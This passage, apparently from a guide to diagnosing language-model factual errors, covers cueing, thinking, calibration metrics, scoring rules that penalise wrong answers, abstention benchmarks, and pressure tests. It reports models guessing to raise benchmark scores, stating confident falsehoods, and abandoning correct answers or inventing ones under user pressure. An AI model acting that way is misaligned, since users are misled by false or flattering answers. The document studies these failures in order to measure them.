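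If most paraphrases produce "Oasis" while the original wording keeps producing "Arctic Monkeys", that is convincing evidence that the model has stored the fact. If only a few paraphrases produce "Oasis", asking about other Manchester clubs will show whether the band is just the model's default answer.

### Supplying the first token

In first-token cueing, the tester starts the model's reply with the first token of the right answer and lets the model continue. *On the Tip of the Tongue* bases this method on how people can recall a word once they hear its first sound.

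Suppose a tokenizer splits "Oasis" into "O" and "asis". With invented probabilities, the two replies might develop like this:

| Condition | Reply so far | Most likely next tokens | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | Nothing | "Arctic" 45%, "The" 15%, "O" 3% | The model writes "Arctic" |
| No cue | "Arctic" | "Monkeys" 98% | The model writes "Monkeys" |
| Cue | Nothing | "Arctic" 45%, "The" 15%, "O" 3% | The tester writes "O" |
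| Cue | "O" | "asis" 80%, "cean" 7% | The model writes "asis" |
| Cue | "Oasis" | End of reply 95% | The model stops |

The tester changes only the first step of the answer. After the cue "O", the model still has to choose "asis" (Oasis) over "cean" (Ocean Colour Scene), then stop in the right place. It can fail to stop even when the cue is the whole answer. Given "Colorado", Llama 3.1 8B continued to "Colorado River".

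The cue must be the token that the model's own tokenizer would produce. Llama's accuracy fell when the cues were single letters instead, and in one case its answer changed from George Carlin to Gore Vidal. If the tokenizer treats "Oasis" as one token, the cue is the whole answer. The main results therefore leave out questions with one-token answers, which are about a tenth of the English questions.

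The researchers tested 16 open models with between 270 million and 72 billion parameters on three sets of English questions. The cue corrected between 40% and 49% of the errors in 13 of the models, and 22%, 32% and 33% in the three weakest. In the 13 stronger models, it also made 4% to 12% of the previously correct answers wrong, perhaps partly because the cue fits only one version of the answer and the model would otherwise have given another.

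Model size made little difference to the share of errors the cue corrected. It corrected 47% of errors in Llama 3.1 70B and 46% in the 8B version, although the larger model made about a third fewer errors. Language made more difference, because the first token reveals more of the answer in some languages than in others. In Russian, Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and Korean, the first token was often a single character, and the gains were generally smaller than in English. Pass rates from different languages or tokenizers are therefore not directly comparable.

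### What the simple controls leave open

Three controls show that the content of the cue matters. A random first token reduced accuracy in every model, by 22.7 percentage points on average. In two Llama models, a plausible but wrong first token reduced accuracy by 7 to 15 points, while the correct token raised it by 9 to 23 points on the same questions. Starting the answer with "Given the question, my answer is:" changed Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by less than one point.

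None of this shows that the model had stored the answer. A correct hint should help even someone who doesn't know the answer, and a wrong one should mislead them. Anyone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" can guess Paris. The "Oasis" example has the same weakness, since it is an obvious guess for a British band beginning with "O".

A correction is stronger evidence of recall if the model had ranked the right token highly before receiving it as a cue, because the model was already close to the answer. The cue contributes much more information when the token had ranked low. Averaged across the 16 models, the cue corrected 65.5% of errors when the token had ranked between second and fifth, but 30.3% when it had ranked below 1,000th.

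As with completion, questions about events after the model's training ended show how much guessing contributes. If a share a of the real errors pass and a share g of these control questions pass, a rough estimate of the share of errors with a stored answer is

(a − g)/(1 − g).

If 46% of the errors and 20% of the controls passed, the estimate would be about a third. This estimate assumes that the cue brings out every stored fact and that the controls are as easy to guess as the real questions. If the cue misses some stored facts, the true share is higher.

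### The crossed-cue control

*On the Tip of the Tongue* also contains a more demanding control. The researchers took questions for which none of the model's leading candidates for the start of an answer could lead to the right one. They paired questions from the same set whose answers were of the same type, such as two locations or two people. If the answers were Paris and London, the model received both questions with "P" and both with "L".

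Each token was therefore the right cue for one question and the wrong cue for the other. This matters because some tokens, such as "Leon", have an almost automatic continuation ("Leonardo"). The analysis used only cases in which the model had originally given the two starts probabilities within a factor of about 2.7 of each other.

The researchers then compared how confidently the model continued, using entropy, which is low when one next token is much more probable than the others. If the cue only narrowed down the options, the model should continue the right start more confidently about half the time.

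| Model | More confident after the right start | Answer changed after the right start | Answer changed after the wrong start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 74% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.0% | 60% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.2% | 83% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.0% | 80% | 83% |

All four models changed their original answers at least as often when given a wrong start as when given a right one, so a changed answer does not show that the model recognised the right start. The models did tend to continue the right start more confidently. For Llama 3.1 8B, choosing the start it continued more confidently raised exact-match accuracy on these questions from 15.3% to 25.3%. Always giving it the right start raised accuracy to 30.1%.

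The preference is clear across thousands of questions, but it is weak evidence about any one of them. Suppose a model always favours the right start when it recognises the answer and otherwise favours each start equally often. A rate of 66.7% would then mean it recognises the answer to a third of the questions, and a rate of 60% would mean a fifth. If recognition does not always produce this preference, the shares would be higher.

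Matching the type of answer still leaves some clues. The answers to two questions might both be people, one a Russian composer and the other a Scottish footballer. "Sh" suits the composer better than "Mc" does, even if the model hasn't learned who wrote the piece. The researchers repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with finer types, such as cities and countries. The share of pairs in which confidence was higher with the right cues fell only from 72.2% to 68.8%, but the finer types would not remove clues about nationality or period.

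For the Boardwalk error, a tester could compare "O" with the first tokens of the names of similar Manchester bands, such as Happy Mondays and James. The tester should then repeat the comparison with a question about a club where neither Oasis nor the other bands made their debut. A preference for "O" that appears only with the Boardwalk would be good evidence that the model connects the club with Oasis.

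### When a cue fails, or only a cue works

A failed cue is weak evidence that the fact is missing. "The" is a useless cue for The Stone Roses, for example, because so many band names begin with it. A model may also give the right answer but spoil it by continuing, or a grader may reject the right answer. In Llama 3.1 70B, 19% of the errors remained after the researchers supplied every opening of the answer, up to and including the full answer. Those errors are unlikely to show much about whether the model stored the facts. The grader probably caused some of them, since it wrongly rejected 13 answers and wrongly accepted one in a check of 200.

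A successful cue doesn't by itself fix the error, because in normal use nobody knows the right token in advance. The researchers tried to find it by starting Llama 3.1 8B's answer with each letter and digit in turn. At least one of the 36 answers was correct for 64.2% of the questions, but choosing the answer with the highest total probability under the model raised accuracy by only 2.1 points, to 52.2%.

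This happened because the model was too confident when continuing from its own preferred first character. On questions where that character was wrong, the model was more confident continuing from the right character than from a typical alternative 82.7% of the time, but more confident than from its own wrong character only 39.9% of the time. So a model can rank the right answer above arbitrary alternatives and still rank its own wrong answer, such as "Arctic Monkeys", higher.

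Recognition tests can also offer complete answers to choose from. In *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026), models passed the matching recognition test for 37.8% of the facts they had failed to recall. Any such figure should be compared with the pass rate from random guessing, which would be 25% with four options.

### Letting the model think

It is less obvious why thinking should help a model remember a date than why it helps with a long calculation. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied this with three models whose thinking can be switched on and off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. It used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, whose questions follow simple templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

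They measured success by *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If n samples include c correct ones, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With five correct answers among 100 samples, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is about 42%.

Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets, with k as high as 100, so sampling more answers without thinking was a poor substitute. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, thinking nearly doubled the score at some values of k. Larger values of k also make a correct guess more likely. A model with a 1% chance of guessing an answer has a 63% chance of guessing it at least once in 100 independent attempts. The researchers chose EntityQuestions templates with many possible answers to make guessing harder.

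Breaking complex questions into steps doesn't seem to explain the gain from thinking. About 90% of the SimpleQA Verified questions involve a single step, and Gekhman and colleagues found no evidence that thinking helped more with the complex ones, though there were too few of these to rule out a difference. Calderon and colleagues also concluded that greater variety among the answers was not the main reason thinking helped in their tests.

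### More computation

A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens before the answer lets it do more computation. To test whether the extra computation alone helps, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thoughts with "Let me think.", repeated to match the length of the original text.

The filler raised accuracy on a single attempt from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. With real thinking, accuracy was 27.9% and 56.9% on slightly smaller versions of the same sets. Most of the improvement from thinking on a single attempt may therefore come from extra computation. But over repeated attempts, no length of filler fully matched real thinking.

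To test whether thinking mode alone improved the model's answers, whatever the thoughts contained, the researchers wrote "Let me think." only once in that mode. The long filler did better, so the mode alone did not explain the whole benefit. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit of filler grew until the input was about 2,000 tokens long and then declined.

One example of the effect in the paper is a question about the year the inventor Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without thinking, the model answered 2019. It gave the right year, 2018, after thoughts that contained no useful facts and after the long filler, but not after the short filler. The example is suggestive, but the two answers are only a year apart, so luck could explain the correct ones.

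*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) also found that filler helps open models, this time on tasks that require them to retrieve facts and use them. When a version of Kimi had to add two retrieved numbers, 50 counting tokens raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer. Because these tasks involve calculation as well as recall, the results support the idea that filler provides extra computation more directly than the idea that it improves recall.

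### Related facts

The content of the thoughts also helps. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that Gemini wrote while thinking and removed those that repeated the question or stated the answer. They then gave the remaining facts back to the model, either as context with thinking switched off or in place of its thoughts. For comparison, they gave the model meaningless text of about the same length.

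The facts helped considerably more than the meaningless text in both modes. On EntityQuestions, replacing the model's thoughts with a short list of facts worked as well as full thinking. Related facts therefore help in a way that extra computation does not, an effect the researchers call factual priming.

When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, the model named Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings and correctly named Birendra. It also answered correctly with thinking off when given this list without the statement that Birendra was the tenth. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

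The model may have recalled the answer, or it may have worked it out from the order of succession, which Calderon and colleagues call inference without encoding. The distinction matters for diagnosis because a correct answer may show only that the model has stored other facts from which the answer follows.

A list of related facts can also contain the answer without identifying it. While thinking about the Boardwalk, a model might write that Oasis, Happy Mondays and The Stone Roses all came from the Manchester area. The right name is then in the model's context, which makes the open question more like a multiple-choice one. When Gekhman and colleagues removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the list helped less, but still considerably more than filler.

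When thinking corrects an error, a tester should read the thoughts, then try replacing them with filler of the same length and, separately, with only the facts they state. If the filler also produces the correct answer, "Oasis", inference from written facts can't explain the success. If only the facts work, the tester should remove any that name Oasis or lead to it by elimination, and try again.

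### Why thinking can fail

A model can write false facts while thinking. Gekhman and colleagues checked these facts with a search-enabled version of Gemini. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the facts in the thoughts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions may produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with false facts still did worse, but by much less than those totals suggest. The comparison can't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, though they plausibly sometimes do. If a model writes that Arctic Monkeys named their demos after the club where they started, it will probably give Arctic Monkeys as its answer.

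A model may also reason poorly about questions that require recalling facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, reasoning models do not reason as well as they can on such questions. Further training with rewards for correct trivia answers raised GPT-OSS-20B's TriviaQA score by 27.1 points on exact match and 9.9 points on a second measure. Some of the 27.1-point gain may reflect better formatting. On SimpleQA, the gains were only 1.5 and 0.6 points.

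A wrong answer after thinking therefore doesn't establish that the model lacks the fact. Before concluding that it does, a tester should at least ask the model explicitly to think step by step, sample several answers and check whether the same false statement led to the error in all of them.

### When cueing and thinking disagree

For the two Llama models that had both one attempt with a cue and 16 with thinking, the rates in *On the Tip of the Tongue* imply the following split:

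| Result | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct the error | 35.5% | 28.8% |
| Only thinking corrects it | 23.8% | 18.4% |
| Only the cue corrects it | 10.8% | 17.9% |
| Neither corrects it | 29.9% | 35.0% |

The two tests classify about 65% of the errors the same way. About half would match by chance, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.3. The tests are therefore not interchangeable measures of whether a fact is stored.

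The researchers treat a correct answer with thinking as a sign that the model has stored the fact, and attribute this criterion to Calderon and colleagues. But their storage tests turn thinking off, since a model that thinks can work out an answer it has not stored. When only thinking corrects an error, the model may therefore have inferred the answer or guessed it by luck, or it may have stored the fact but failed to recall it because the first token was a poor cue.

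If only the cue produces the right answer, the main risk is that the model guessed from the hint, which the crossed-cue control can help to detect. If both the cue and reasoning produce it, recall failure is the better explanation, provided that the answer is hard to guess. A model could guess a famous name such as Oasis in both tests, since thinking about Manchester bands and seeing an "O" both lead towards it. If neither works, rephrasing and completion should also be tried before the error is attributed to missing knowledge. If a paraphrase then reliably produces the answer, that success outweighs the earlier failures, because the model received no part of the answer and no extra time to work it out.

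## Testing whether the model knows that it may be wrong

Completion, rephrasing and cues all test the candidate answer. What the model does with that candidate depends on the probability it assigns to "Arctic Monkeys" being right, and on how high that probability must be before it answers.

People often call a model "overconfident" when it states falsehoods without hedging, but the word can refer to three different faults. The model may be as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. It may be too confident in all its answers. Or it may estimate its chance of being right well, but still answer when that chance is low.

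### Ranking, level and bar

Suppose that two invented models answer the same ten questions, and that both get the first five right and the last five wrong.

| Question | Result for both models | Model A's confidence | Model B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 99% | 50% |
| 2 | Right | 98% | 50% |
| 3 | Right | 97% | 50% |
| 4 | Right | 96% | 50% |
| 5 | Right | 90% | 50% |
| 6 | Wrong | 95% | 50% |
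| 7 | Wrong | 85% | 50% |
| 8 | Wrong | 80% | 50% |
| 9 | Wrong | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | Wrong | 65% | 50% |

*Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has more confidence + half the tied pairs) / all pairs.

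Pairing each of the five right answers with each of the five wrong ones gives 25 pairs. Model A ranks every pair correctly except questions 5 and 6, so its AUROC is 24/25, or 0.96. Model B ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

*Calibration* is how well the level of confidence matches accuracy. To calculate the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin b:

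ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

With bins ten points wide, six of model A's answers fall in the top bin. Their average confidence is 95.8% and their accuracy 83.3%, a gap of 12.5 points. The other four are all wrong, so their gap equals their average confidence, 76.25 points. The ECE is 0.6 × 12.5 + 0.4 × 76.25 = 38 points. Model B's confidence is 50% and half of its answers are right, so its ECE is zero.

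The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (confidence − outcome)².

A lower Brier score is better. Model A scores 0.33 and model B scores 0.25, even though model B's confidence doesn't help identify its errors. The Brier score depends on both how a model's confidence ranks its answers and the overall level of that confidence, so it can't show which of the two caused a poor score.

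The *answering threshold*, or bar, is the confidence at which the model switches from abstaining to answering. To find it, a tester can ask each question twice, once for a best guess with a confidence and once with permission to abstain. The threshold is the confidence τ at which the model answers half the time:

P(answers | confidence = τ) = 0.5.

Kumaran and colleagues' crossover point of about 77% for GPT-4o is such a threshold. If models A and B answer all ten questions even when allowed to abstain, A's threshold must be below 65% and B's below 50%.

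The two models need different repairs. If model A answered only when its confidence was above 95%, it would give four right answers and no wrong ones, but withhold one right answer. Lowering all its confidence levels would have a similar effect. No threshold helps model B, because any threshold accepts either all ten of its answers or none. A tester should choose the threshold on one set of questions and check it on another, since one that works on ten answers may do so by luck.

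Real tests also need far more than ten answers. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers with 50% confidence each, exactly five will be right only about a quarter of the time, so the model will usually appear slightly miscalibrated.

All these measures describe sets of answers, so a single confident error doesn't establish miscalibration. Even a calibrated model will be wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. Before attributing the "Arctic Monkeys" error to miscalibration, the tester has to show that the model is overconfident, or answers too readily, on similar questions. The results also hold only for the prompt that produced them, since a model that is calibrated in neutral conditions may still fabricate under pressure.

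### Four ways to measure confidence

One approach uses the probability of the answer's first token as the model's confidence. If the model gives "Arctic" 45% and the next most likely token 15%, its confidence is 45%. A variant uses the gap between the two, here 30 points. The tester has to skip opening words such as "The answer is", and the method works badly for answers like The Stone Roses, because many band names start with "The".

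Testers can also ask the same question several times, at a temperature above zero, and measure how often the answers agree. *Semantic entropy* refines this by grouping answers by meaning, so that "Oasis" and "the band Oasis" count as the same answer. It is low when most of the answers share one meaning. Agreement shows how consistently the model gives an answer, but the answer may still be wrong, because a model can repeat a falsehood it has learned as consistently as a fact.

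A third method is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. This works with any chatbot, but the number is generated text like the rest of the reply, and models don't always use it as intended. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) asked 14 models for a confidence after every reply and told them to report zero if they had given no factual answer. The models reported zero after 6.9% to 79.6% of their abstentions, with a median of 35.6%. When Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 ignored the instruction, they mostly gave high values, such as 0.95 to 0.98, which plausibly meant that they were confident in declining.

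A tester who pooled those numbers with the rest would conclude that the models were highly confident in answers they never gave. Şenol and colleagues therefore calculate calibration only from answers the models gave without hedging. This lowered one model's calibration score by 0.225 and raised another's by 0.145, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with pooling all the numbers.

Finally, the tester can let the model abstain and see whether it does. This measures the behaviour that users care about, but the result depends on both the model's confidence and its threshold for answering. The wording of the prompt also matters. Kim and colleagues found that permission to say "I don't know" turned most confabulations into expressed doubt. A widely used prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, encourages models to admit ignorance because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong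 answer". The prompt doesn't specify how much better, so each model has to set its own threshold.

Tests should measure confidence on the version of the model that people use, because post-training can change how confident a model is. Kalai and colleagues reprint results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

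### Confident errors about known facts

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason not to use confidence to diagnose errors by assuming that an unsure model lacks the fact and a sure one has it. The researchers looked for errors that models made with high certainty on questions they could answer correctly.

From two trivia sets, they first selected questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, one with greedy decoding and five with sampling. They then asked the same questions again with one of two introductions placed before them. In the "child" version, someone asks for help with a school project. In the "Alice–Bob" version, which includes deliberate spelling mistakes, two students are taking a hard test on which guessing is better than leaving a blank.

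Some of the answers were now wrong. To decide which of these errors were "certain", the researchers chose the certainty cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each. They repeated this with the first token's probability, the gap in probability between the top two tokens, and semantic entropy.

Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the cut-off, depending on the model, the introduction and the measure. Many right answers were below it. The same errors tended to be above it with both introductions. For the chat version of Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, the two sets of errors above the cut-off overlapped by 36% (questions in both sets divided by questions in either), compared with 8% for randomly chosen errors.

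Right and wrong answers will overlap somewhat on any imperfect measure, and the cut-off for "certain" was not always high. For the base version of Mistral in the child setting, it was a probability of only 0.5, and about 20% of the errors exceeded it. In the chat version, however, about 20% of the errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. The models were also small by today's standards; the largest was Gemma 2 27B.

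These errors have more than one cause. Missing knowledge is an unlikely one, since the models answered correctly under ordinary conditions. Recall failure best fits the errors in the child version. In the Alice–Bob version, pressure is also a possible cause because the models were encouraged to guess.

Simhi and colleagues also tested methods that withhold an answer when certainty is low. All of them missed a substantial share of the errors, and the method based on agreement across samples did worst. A stricter cut-off would catch more errors but also block more correct answers.

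High confidence doesn't show that the answer is right or that the fact is missing. Low confidence is ambiguous too. Suppose that a model is unsure in 70% of its errors from missing knowledge and 60% of its recall failures. If it was unsure about the Boardwalk, that would multiply the odds of missing knowledge by only 0.7/0.6, or about 1.2. Simhi and colleagues studied only known facts, so we can't get the real figures from their results. Until someone measures them, a tester should use completion and rephrasing to find out whether the fact is stored, and use confidence to explain why the model asserted the wrong answer.

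### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

A model that answers too readily may be doing what its training rewarded, since guessing can raise but never lower a score that counts only correct answers. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who guess on an exam that doesn't penalize mistakes.

When a benchmark gives no credit for "I don't know", a model that always guesses will rank above one that knows the same facts but admits its ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no such credit. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but might still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing something made up. They argue that adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

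The proposed penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer makes answering break even when the model's probability of being right equals the chosen threshold t. If a wrong answer loses k points, a model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − k(1 − p) when it answers, which is positive when p is greater than k/(1 + k). Setting k/(1 + k) equal to t gives k = t/(1 − t).

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this threshold, but their formula gives 3.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, one with a 75% chance would break even, and one with a 90% chance would gain 0.6.

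Under this rule, model A in the table would answer the eight questions on which its confidence exceeds 75%. It would get five right and three wrong, and score 5 − 9 = −4. Model B would abstain every time and score zero. If model A answered only when its confidence exceeded 95%, it would score 4. Model A therefore loses points because its confidence is inflated, and its ability to rank answers improves its score only with a suitable threshold.

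*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the formula for any set of rewards, known as the Chow threshold:

t = (reward for abstaining − reward for a wrong answer) / (reward for a right answer − reward for a wrong answer).

With rewards of 0, −3 and 1, this is again 3/4.

Stating the rewards in the prompt also lets researchers test whether a model adjusts how confident it must be before it answers. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026) does this with models that process images as well as text. Under one set of rules, a right answer earns three points and a wrong one loses one, so answering raises the expected score when confidence is above 25%. Under the other, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses four, so the threshold is 80%. A model that follows the rules should answer fewer questions under the second set.

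The comparison also measures discrimination. The tester scores the model's answers under the lenient rules, then compares accuracy on the questions it still answered under the strict rules with accuracy on those it dropped. If model A first answered all ten questions and then only its top four, its accuracy would be 100% on the questions it kept and 17% on those it dropped. A model that dropped questions at random would show no gap on average. The model doesn't have to state a percentage, which avoids the problems that Şenol and colleagues ran into.

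### Objections to the penalty rule

The ideal penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use, because a false dosage does more harm than a false answer in a pub quiz. Kalai and colleagues accept this, but argue that even an arbitrary penalty is fair if the test states its confidence threshold, because a single model can then do best at every threshold by adjusting when it answers. If the threshold is unstated, developers have to guess how errors will be scored, and no imperfect model can do best at every threshold.

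Right, wrong and "I don't know" are also crude categories. "Sometime in autumn" may be a better reply than either a false date or "I don't know", but the rule has no category for it. Kalai and colleagues accept this but argue that adding "I don't know" is an improvement on having only right and wrong.

A more serious problem is that the rule determines when a model should answer but does not help it estimate p. Model B avoids losing points by not answering, which is no use to anyone who needs an answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* therefore proposes reporting the expected score and abstention rate together with a Brier or similar score for the model's stated confidence.

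The argument shows that guessing improves scores when answers are marked only right or wrong, but it doesn't show how much of any model's guessing comes from developers' efforts to raise benchmark scores. Training on human preferences could also favour confident replies. To measure the effect of scoring, someone would have to train the same model with and without a penalty for wrong answers and compare the results.

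At least one developer now trains for abstention directly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes teaching a model to answer factual questions only when it knows the answer, which took up about 3% of its reinforcement learning. The developers sampled an earlier version of the model 16 times per question at six levels of reasoning effort. For examples of abstaining, they used questions that the model always either declined or got wrong, and for examples of answering, they used questions that it always either declined or got right. They report that the trained model abstains selectively rather than just answering less often.

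This selection avoids training the model to decline questions about facts that it can produce with some effort. But a stored fact that it never produces would count as unknown, so the training could teach the model to decline when the right fix would be to improve its recall.

### Benchmarks that score abstention

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs the best-known test that penalises wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without tools, and a grader sorts the replies into c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstentions. The test reports three scores:

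- Accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get right. The net score deducts one point for each wrong answer, so answering raises the model's expected score only when its confidence is above 50%.

The 2025 models ranked quite differently on accuracy than on hallucination rate. Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right only 16% of the time, but its hallucination rate was 26%.

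In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the questions that had become too easy and corrected faulty ones. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page lists 3,000 questions for the new version. On its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, the models again rank in a different order on each measure. In the table, approximate figures and upper limits follow from the published scores and the formulas.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
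|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | About 22% | About 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | About 59% | About 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Below 50% | Below 4% | 4% | 46 or less |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate. Which model is preferable depends on the penalty for an error. If each error loses k points, Fable 5.1 scores about 68 − 22k and Carbon about 59 − 5k. Fable 5.1 therefore leads if the penalty is less than about half a point, which corresponds to a confidence threshold t of roughly a third. At t = 0.75, where the penalty is three points, Carbon would lead by about 44 to 2. These scores hold only if the models would answer the same questions whatever the penalty, but Fable 5.1 might well abstain more if the prompt stated a large one.

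A low hallucination rate doesn't necessarily show that a model knows when it may be wrong. A model can achieve a low rate by declining nearly every question, including ones it could have answered. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The rates also cover different questions for different models. Fable 5.1's rate comes from the 32% of questions that it didn't get right, which may be unusually hard or misleading. A fairer comparison of two models would use only the questions that both missed.

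To check whether a model declines the questions it would get wrong or just answers fewer questions, a tester can ask for its best guess on the ones it declined. If it gets 5% of those right and 90% of the ones it answered, it was mostly declining questions it would have got wrong. If the two figures are close, it was just answering fewer questions.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of a single net score. A model that abstained every time would have scored zero, enough for fourth place among the 36 models in the original test, though all of them attempted at least 42% of the questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives accuracy, wrong answers and abstentions separately because of this weakness. Its grader counts a hedged answer as an abstention, whereas Haas and colleagues would mark "possibly Arctic Monkeys" wrong, so abstention rates from different reports may not be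 comparable.

Mainstream rankings have begun to take errors into account, as Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced an overall intelligence index in October in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and avoiding hallucinations for 5%. The firm also uses a multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam that includes an option to decline. The original exam was one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for abstaining.

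However, combining accuracy with a hallucination rate can penalize a model for answering correctly. Suppose that a model gets 68 questions right and 22 wrong and declines ten. It earns 10 × 0.68 + 5 × (1 − 22/32) = 8.36 points towards the index. If it then answers one of the declined questions correctly, it earns 10 × 0.69 + 5 × (1 − 22/31) = 8.35. Its score falls slightly because the same 22 errors are now a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each error avoids this problem.

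### Questions that the model should not be able to answer

Şenol and colleagues instead ask mainly about things a model cannot know. Their test has 3,000 questions, divided equally among invented people and things, events after the model's training, very obscure facts, and documents from which the researchers removed the answer. The model answers with thinking and search turned off.

A program labels each reply as an abstention, a hedged answer, or an unhedged answer that is right or wrong. The "epistemic honesty quotient" combines three scores:

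- Restraint, with a weight of 0.30, is the share of replies that abstain or hedge.
- Avoidance of false assertions, with a weight of 0.45, is one minus the share of unhedged wrong answers.
- Calibration, with a weight of 0.25, is one minus the ECE of the unhedged answers.

The table shows five of the 14 models.

| Model | Restraint | Avoidance of false assertions | Calibration | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
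| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The first two scores are nearly the same measure. They differ only by the share of unhedged right answers, which are rare in this test, and their correlation across models is 0.99. Calibration is less closely related to them. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest of the 14 models on restraint but only middling on calibration, while GPT-5.4-mini answered most questions and had the second-best calibration. The correlation between restraint and calibration was 0.33, but with so few models the true figure could be anywhere from slightly negative to fairly strong.

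The program's labels are a weak point. Two people independently labelled 560 replies and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91. The program's agreement with the final human labels was only 0.41 for the four categories, and 0.67 for the simpler distinction between restraint and an unhedged answer. It underestimated restraint by about 14 points on average, and by less for the Claude models than for the others. The four Claude models still ranked in the top four with human labels, so the broad ranking is more trustworthy than the individual scores.

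A model that declines every question would also show high restraint on unanswerable ones. To check for this in the document questions, Şenol and colleagues restored the missing answers to the documents. In 95.8% of pairs, the models held back when the answer was missing and gave it correctly when it was present. The models were therefore very good at telling whether a document contained the answer, but their scores on these questions showed no clear relationship with their scores on the other three groups, which test the limits of what a model has learned.

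Those three groups had no answerable counterparts. Claude Haiku 4.5's restraint may therefore reflect a high threshold for answering as much as good judgement, especially since it also declined 82% of the questions in Epoch AI's run of SimpleQA Verified. A tester who asks about the debut of an invented band should also ask about similarly obscure real bands, including some whose debuts the model can name when asked for its best guess. If the model declines both kinds of question equally often, its threshold is too high for those facts, and declining to answer about the invented band is no evidence that it can tell what it knows.

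## Testing whether pressure produced the answer

A model that declines to say where an invented band made its debut may still name a club once a user demands an answer. Good calibration in neutral conditions doesn't rule this out, so the tester has to ask the same question with and without pressure and compare the answers.

Pressure can produce a false answer in two ways. A model may *abandon* a correct answer, for example by saying "Oasis" when asked neutrally but "Arctic Monkeys" when the user insists on that answer. It may also *invent* an answer, for example by saying "I don't know" when asked neutrally but "Arctic Monkeys" when the user won't accept that it doesn't know. Tests for abandonment therefore use questions that the model answers correctly without pressure, and tests for invention use questions that it declines to answer without pressure.

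### Four runs of the same question

| Run | What the tester does | A model that abandons its answer | A model that invents one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral baseline | Asks the plain question and allows "I don't know" | "Oasis" | "I don't know" |
| Pressure | Asks in a new conversation, with one pressure added | "Arctic Monkeys" | "Arctic Monkeys" |
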